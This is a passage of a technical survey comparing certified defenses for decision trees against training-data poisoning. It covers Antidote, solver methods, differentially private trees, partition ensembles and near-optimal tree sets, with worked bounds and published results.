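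The proof shows that at least one useful test remains after corruption. If an attacker corrupts a fraction η of a group, the variance changes by at most η and the covariance by at most 2η, so some test still has a covariance of at least γ · Var(y) − 3η on the corrupted data. A split with covariance c lowers the impurity by at least 16c², on a scale where the maximum impurity is 1. As long as the error is high, the greedy learner can therefore keep finding splits that lower the impurity. For a target error ε, the theorem allows a corruption rate proportional to εγ and requires a tree whose number of leaves is exponential in 1/(γ²ε²).

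These quantities are far from practical ones. With the constants in the proof, the error on clean data is at most

η + 12η/γ + ε.

For γ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and 0.1% corruption, the error bound is 16%. For 1% corruption it is 71%, which is worse than guessing. The proof allows the tree about 10²⁷¹ leaves to reach this error, while the two-level trees in the Antidote experiments have at most four. The theorem helps to explain why greedy learning tolerates noise, but it gives no useful bound for trees this small.

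Blanc and colleagues also show that the allowed corruption rate is nearly the best possible. They construct data in which the label depends on a few features, each weakly correlated with it. The attacker adds examples where all of these features point to the wrong label, in the proportion that cancels the correlations. Every test then has zero gain, so the learner may keep splitting on irrelevant features and can fail to reach a low error until the tree is exponentially large in the number of features. The attack needs less corruption when the best tests are weaker, which is consistent with the low certified rates on COMPAS, where even the best first split barely separates the labels.

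Even with better constants, the theorem would not certify an individual prediction, because it bounds the average error. Suppose it guaranteed an error of at most 5% for both the clean tree and any poisoned one. The two trees could then disagree on at most 10% of inputs. But different attacks could change the predictions for different inputs, so every input might be in that 10% for some attack. A learner could therefore have a low guaranteed average error without any of its predictions being robust.

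### More precise proofs

The undecided region can shrink when a better attack shows that a prediction is vulnerable or a better proof shows that it is robust. Using the exact score ranges described earlier is the easiest improvement, and it is enough for the input 5 with a budget of 1 or 2. For a budget of 3, the analysis has to relate quantities that Antidote bounds separately.

One useful relation is the difference between two splits' scores on the same training set, which would rule out the split x ≤ 3. Timber already compares splits this way for single flips. It decides whether a point is stable by computing the effect of the same flip on both splits.

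Larger budgets create many more cases. Two tests sort the points into four groups by their answers, and with two labels that makes eight counts. Up to 64 deletions can be distributed among these counts in about 12 billion ways, and the tool would have to compare many pairs of tests. A practical version would need a formula or a good bound instead of this enumeration.

The analysis could also record which deletions lead the learner to choose each split. For example, the learner can choose x ≤ 0 only if all three deleted points were above 10, so no deletions remain that could change the label. A relational abstract domain, which keeps such connections, would be more precise than intervals, but it would have to carry these conditions down every branch of the tree.

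A solver could go further and keep every connection. For a one-level tree, the problem would have a yes-or-no variable for each training point, indicating whether the attacker contributed it, and the sum of these variables could be at most n. Further constraints would require one split to score no worse than any other, and the side containing the input to have a majority label different from the original prediction. Given enough time, the solver would either find a solution for some split, which is a counterexample, or show that no split has one, which proves the prediction robust.

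No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for tree learners. The closest evidence on how much computation such precision requires comes from models trained by gradient descent, where researchers have moved from intervals to solvers.

### The price of precision in gradient training

Interval methods for gradient training are fast but lose the same kind of information as Antidote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates an interval for each model parameter after every update. To cover the removal of up to n points, it finds, separately for each parameter, the n removals that change that parameter's average gradient most. A real attacker has to remove the same points for all the parameters at once. The method loses information by ignoring this constraint, but each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary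 one.

Errors also build up from one update to the next. Suppose a parameter w lies in [1, 2] and an update subtracts half of it. The new value, w/2, lies in [0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0.5, 1] from [1, 2] and gets [0, 1.5], because it treats the two quantities as independent. The computed range has widened from 1 to 1.5 when it should have narrowed to 0.5.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this by giving each whole training step to a solver. It writes the step as a mixed-integer bilinear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and some constraints multiply two variables. The solver finds the exact lowest and highest value of each parameter after the step. The method carries only these intervals into the next step, so it still loses some information between steps.

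They compared this with an interval method on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of points in the plane, using 100 training points and a network with about 100 parameters. The attacker could move every feature of every training point by up to a fixed distance:

| Largest change to a feature | Certified accuracy with intervals (%) | Certified accuracy with the solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
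| 0.001 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 71.5 | 81.4 |

The solver certifies no more for the two smaller changes, and about ten percentage points more for the largest. It is much slower in every case. Even for the smallest change, one pass through the data takes 19 seconds instead of about 0.01. Widening the network's layers from 20 to 30 neurons makes a pass almost six times slower. Lorenz and colleagues also found that increasing the allowed change from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the number of cases the solver explored in the first two steps from 116 to 174,552.

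This suggests using a solver only when intervals fail. A tool for decision trees could do the same by certifying the easy predictions with Antidote's lightweight analysis and passing the undecided ones to a solver.

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 removes the remaining loss by encoding all the training steps together. It requires so much computation that their experiments were limited to single-layer models with 80 to 320 training points. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour only when at most five labels could be flipped. Retraining on every possible set of flips is feasible for up to about four flips, so the solver extended the exact results only slightly.

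The solver's partial results are useful even if it runs out of time. Every solution it finds along the way is a working attack, and at any moment it also has a proved limit on the damage any attack could do. The gap between that limit and the damage from the strongest attack found shows how much remains undecided. For budgets of six or more flips, the method still gave valid guarantees, while existing interval-based methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all of the paper's experiments.

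Trees might be easier for a solver. Even the small model that Sosnin and colleagues trained on Iris goes through 16 updates, each depending on all the earlier ones. A two-level tree makes at most two choices along an input's path, each based only on counts. But the solver would have to compare hundreds or thousands of possible tests at each choice, and the MNIST subset of ones and sevens has 13,007 training images instead of 100. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects matters more.

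## Other guarantees for trees trained on poisoned data

Antidote tries to certify the predictions of an ordinary greedy tree learner. Other guarantees are possible if the user changes the learner. A learner can add randomness so that no single point matters much, or train many trees on separate parts of the data so that each point affects only one tree. A learner that finds the best tree overall, instead of choosing splits greedily, also allows a different kind of proof.

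### Differentially private trees

Differential privacy is a property of randomized learners. Its original purpose was to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A learner M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one point and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, one point can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105.

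PrivaTree, a learner designed by Vos and colleagues, has this property. It divides the range of each numerical feature into ten equal bins and considers only splits between bins. It then picks a split at random, favoring those with lower Gini impurity, and labels each leaf at random, favoring the majority label. A training point affects only the splits on its own path and one leaf, so a four-level tree divides ε among four splits and a leaf, not among all its nodes.

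Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that a limit on one point's influence also limits the influence of n points. Suppose the attacker changes the data one point at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at least e^(−ε), so n steps multiply it by at least e^(−nε). Expected accuracy is an average of such probabilities, which gives

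expected accuracy after poisoning ≥ e^(−nε) × expected accuracy on clean data.

On a dataset called MagicTelescope, PrivaTree with ε = 0.01 is 58.5% accurate. If an attacker adds or removes ten points, or 0.1% of the training set, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.905 × 58.5%, or 52.9%. Vos and colleagues computed such guarantees for four-level trees on 16 numerical datasets, including these three:

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Guaranteed at 0.1% poisoning | At 0.5% | At 1% |
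|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTelescope | 0.01 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 34.4 | 20.1 |
| MagicTelescope | 0.1 | 65.4 | 24.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bioresponse | 0.01 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
| Higgs | 0.01 | 53.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All 16 datasets have two equally common labels, so guessing is right half the time. With 0.1% poisoning, PrivaTree's guaranteed accuracy is better than guessing on only three of them, and with 0.5% on none. The highest guarantee at 1% is for Bioresponse, where the tree is no better than guessing even on clean data. The guarantees are weakest for large datasets because they depend on the number of poisoned points rather than their share, and 0.1% of Higgs is about 750 points.

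The same theorem gives a better guarantee for accurate trees if we apply it to the error instead of the accuracy:

expected error after poisoning ≤ e^(nε) × expected error on clean data.

For handwritten zeros and ones, PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 is 95.1% accurate. With five poisoned images, the accuracy formula gives a guarantee of 57.7%, and the error formula gives 91.9%. The first guarantee stays above 50% for up to 6 poisoned images, and the second for up to 23. The published figures therefore understate what can be proved from the theorem, but the difference is small when the tree is inaccurate to begin with. On MagicTelescope, switching to the error formula raises the guarantee for ten poisoned points only from 52.9% to 54.1%.

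PrivaTree's guarantee comes with lower accuracy on clean data. Across the datasets in the main comparison, ordinary trees average 76.2% and PrivaTree with ε = 0.1 averages 64.9%. On the zeros and ones, accuracy falls from 99.6% for an ordinary tree to 95.1% with ε = 0.1 and 77.7% with ε = 0.01.

Vos and colleagues also tried a backdoor attack on these images, adding zeros with a trigger in the corner and the label "one". Poisoning 0.01% of the 11,200 training images, about one image, made an ordinary four-level tree mislabel almost every triggered zero, because a test on the trigger can separate that image perfectly from an otherwise pure group of zeros. PrivaTree mislabeled fewer than 20% of them on average, even with 1% of the data poisoned. At 1%, the published bound for ε = 0.01 cannot rule out a success rate of 67%, so PrivaTree resisted this attack much better than the theorem requires,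 though a stronger attack might do more damage.

This probabilistic guarantee concerns the average over the learner's random choices and the test inputs, so it does not certify any individual prediction of the tree the user ends up with. Considering many training runs can give a guarantee for one input. If 90% of the trees trained with ε = 0.1 give an input the same label, the other label has a probability of 10%, and n changes can raise it to at most 10% × e^(0.1n), which stays below half for up to 16 changes. However, the user would have to train many trees to estimate the 90%, and then predict the most common label instead of relying on a single tree.

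### Voting among trees trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each input without random training. The method uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training point into a number, to divide the data into k groups. It then trains a separate model on each group and predicts the label with the most votes. The hash depends only on the point, so adding or removing one point leaves the others in their groups. This affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

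Suppose that 1,000 trees vote 700 to 300 for "benign" over "malignant". As in the nearest-neighbour vote described earlier, each poisoned point can move one vote to the rival label, so 200 changes can tie the vote at 500 each. If the tie-breaking rule favors benign, the prediction is certified for a budget of 200. If it favors malignant, the budget is 199. In general,

certified budget = (winner's votes − rival's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

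where t is 0 if the winner would win a tie with that rival and 1 if it would lose. With more than two labels, the smallest result over all the rivals counts.

Changing a point's features or label counts as two changes, because the altered point may move to a different group. If the attacker can only flip labels, a hash that ignores the label keeps the point in its group, so each flip counts as one change.

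The certified budget cannot exceed half the number of trees. Using more trees raises this limit but leaves each tree with less data. If we divided the 13,007 images of ones and sevens among 1,000 trees, each would get about 13 images, as many points as the running example has. With 100 trees, each would get about 130 images, but the certified budget could not exceed 50.

Using an ensemble of neural networks, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images of all ten handwritten digits against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of color photographs, they could certify half against only nine such changes. Vos and colleagues built an ensemble of 1,000 four-level trees to compare with PrivaTree at up to 1% poisoning. They conclude that the ensemble offers strong guarantees but gives up privacy and interpretability. A person can read one tree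 with 16 leaves, but the ensemble can have 16,000 leaves and may run 4,000 tests on a single input.

Levine and Feizi's guarantee does not cover an ordinary random forest, because its trees train on overlapping random samples. With the usual sampling method, a single point appears in the training data of about 63% of the trees. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes an ensemble of forests trained on disjoint, hash-based parts of the data. The method also evens out the sizes of the training sets, so an added point might displace others, in which case Levine and Feizi's proof may not apply. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves on Levine and Feizi's certificates by changing how the models vote.

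Antidote could also strengthen the vote's certificate, which assumes that one point is enough to change any tree's vote. That assumption is often too pessimistic. If Antidote proved that each of the 700 benign votes would survive one removal, an attacker who can only remove points would have to remove at least two to change each vote. Overturning the 700 to 300 majority takes 201 changed votes if benign wins ties, so the certified budget would rise from 200 to 401.

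### Sets of near-optimal trees

An optimal tree learner searches all trees up to a given depth and returns one with the lowest objective,

objective = share of training points misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ sets the penalty for larger trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, a program that finds every tree whose objective is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. This collection is called a Rashomon set, after Breiman's term for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

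They prove that if n of the |T| training points are removed, the optimal tree for the remaining data is among the trees whose objective on the full data is within 2n/|T| of the lowest. This holds because removing n points changes any tree's share of errors by at most n/|T|. The new optimal tree can improve by that much while the old one gets worse by as much, so their objectives on the full data differ by at most 2n/|T|.

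The bound depends only on how many points are missing, so one set of near-optimal trees contains the optimal trees for every training set in Δn(T). If all the trees in the set give an input the same label, the optimal learner's prediction for that input is robust. This certificate follows directly from the theorem, though Xin and colleagues use the theorem to study how leaving groups of people out of the data affects the good models.

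We can apply this to the 13-point set, with one-level trees and λ = 0. The best tree splits at x ≤ 10 and misclassifies two points. For a budget of 1, the theorem allows two more errors, so we need all the trees with at most four errors. There are five, with splits from x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12, and all of them label the input 5 white, so the prediction is certified. For a budget of 2, the limit rises to six errors. This includes the split x ≤ 3, which misclassifies five points and labels the input black, so the proof fails.

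With λ = 0, however, half the tolerance is enough. If a tree overtakes x ≤ 10 after n removals, it made at most n more errors than x ≤ 10 on the full data, because each removal can reduce the difference by at most one. The same five trees then cover a budget of 2, and the proof succeeds.

No proof is possible for a budget of 3. If three of the white points from 7 to 10 are missing, x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 10 make two errors each, so the optimal learner may choose either. The greedy learner still labels the input 5 white whichever three points are removed, as retraining showed earlier. A certificate for one learner therefore does not necessarily hold for the other, even on the same data.

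The theorem does not cover greedy trees, because a greedy learner may choose a tree outside the near-optimal set. Xin and colleagues trained greedy trees and random forests on many subsets of their data, and most of the resulting trees were not near-optimal. In one comparison, only 196 of 767 distinct random-forest trees were in the set.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to datasets of the same size that differ in up to n points, which covers flipped labels and altered features. The tolerance is still 2n/|T|. In the paper's experiments, more than 80% of the near-optimal models remained after 6% of the data was modified. This is good evidence that the set is stable, but certifying an input requires all the trees in the set to agree on it.

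Agreement among near-optimal trees may be hard to get on real data. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026), the near-optimal set for COMPAS has 3,660 trees with 340 different patterns of predictions. Nobody seems to have measured how many predictions such a set would certify.

The computation can also become too large. TreeFARMS took about 3 seconds on COMPAS with a tolerance of 10% of the lowest objective. If that objective is about 0.35, this tolerance covers the removal of any 1.75% of the data. With a tolerance of 15% and a smaller leaf penalty, the set of near-optimal trees has 10¹² members. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that the time and memory for exact methods grow exponentially with the depth limit and the number of features. Their approximate method is orders of magnitude faster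 and usually finds almost all of the near-optimal trees. But a certificate requires all of them, because a missing tree could be the one the learner would have chosen on the clean data.

### Comparing the guarantees

| | Antidote | Private tree | Partition ensemble | Near-optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | One prediction | Expected accuracy over random training runs | One prediction by majority vote | Every prediction on which the whole set agrees |
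| Learner | Ordinary greedy tree | Randomized greedy tree | Many trees, each from a deterministic learner | Optimal tree with a leaf penalty |
| Changes covered | Removals (Antidote-P adds additions and flips) | Additions and removals | Additions and removals | Removals or altered points |
| Example of a budget | 64 of 13,007 images, for 38% of predictions | 10 of about 10,700 points, with 52.9% accuracy guaranteed | 200 points, for a 700 to 300 vote | 2 of 13 points, for the input 5 |
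| Main cost | Up to hours of computation per input | Lower accuracy on clean data | No single readable tree | Search that grows exponentially with depth and features |

Only Antidote and Antidote-P apply for someone who wants to keep using a greedy tree. If a single readable tree is not essential, the partition ensemble is a good option because its certificates require only counting votes, and its budget can be large when the trees mostly agree. A private tree makes most sense when the training data also needs privacy.

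Recent research has mostly extended the voting approach. The overview of certified defenses in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lists Antidote as the only method specific to decision trees. The paper's own framework is a form of bagging that uses thousands of models and adds noise to the features or labels. On the images of ones and sevens, it certified correct predictions for over 45% of test images when an attacker could alter 2% of the training images and add a trigger to the test image.

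That is four times the share of poisoned data in Antidote's main result, but the attacker there could change each image only slightly and could not change its label. The certificates also depend on a statistical estimate from the sampled models, while Antidote's are exact proofs. The framework works with any type of model, so the members could be decision trees.
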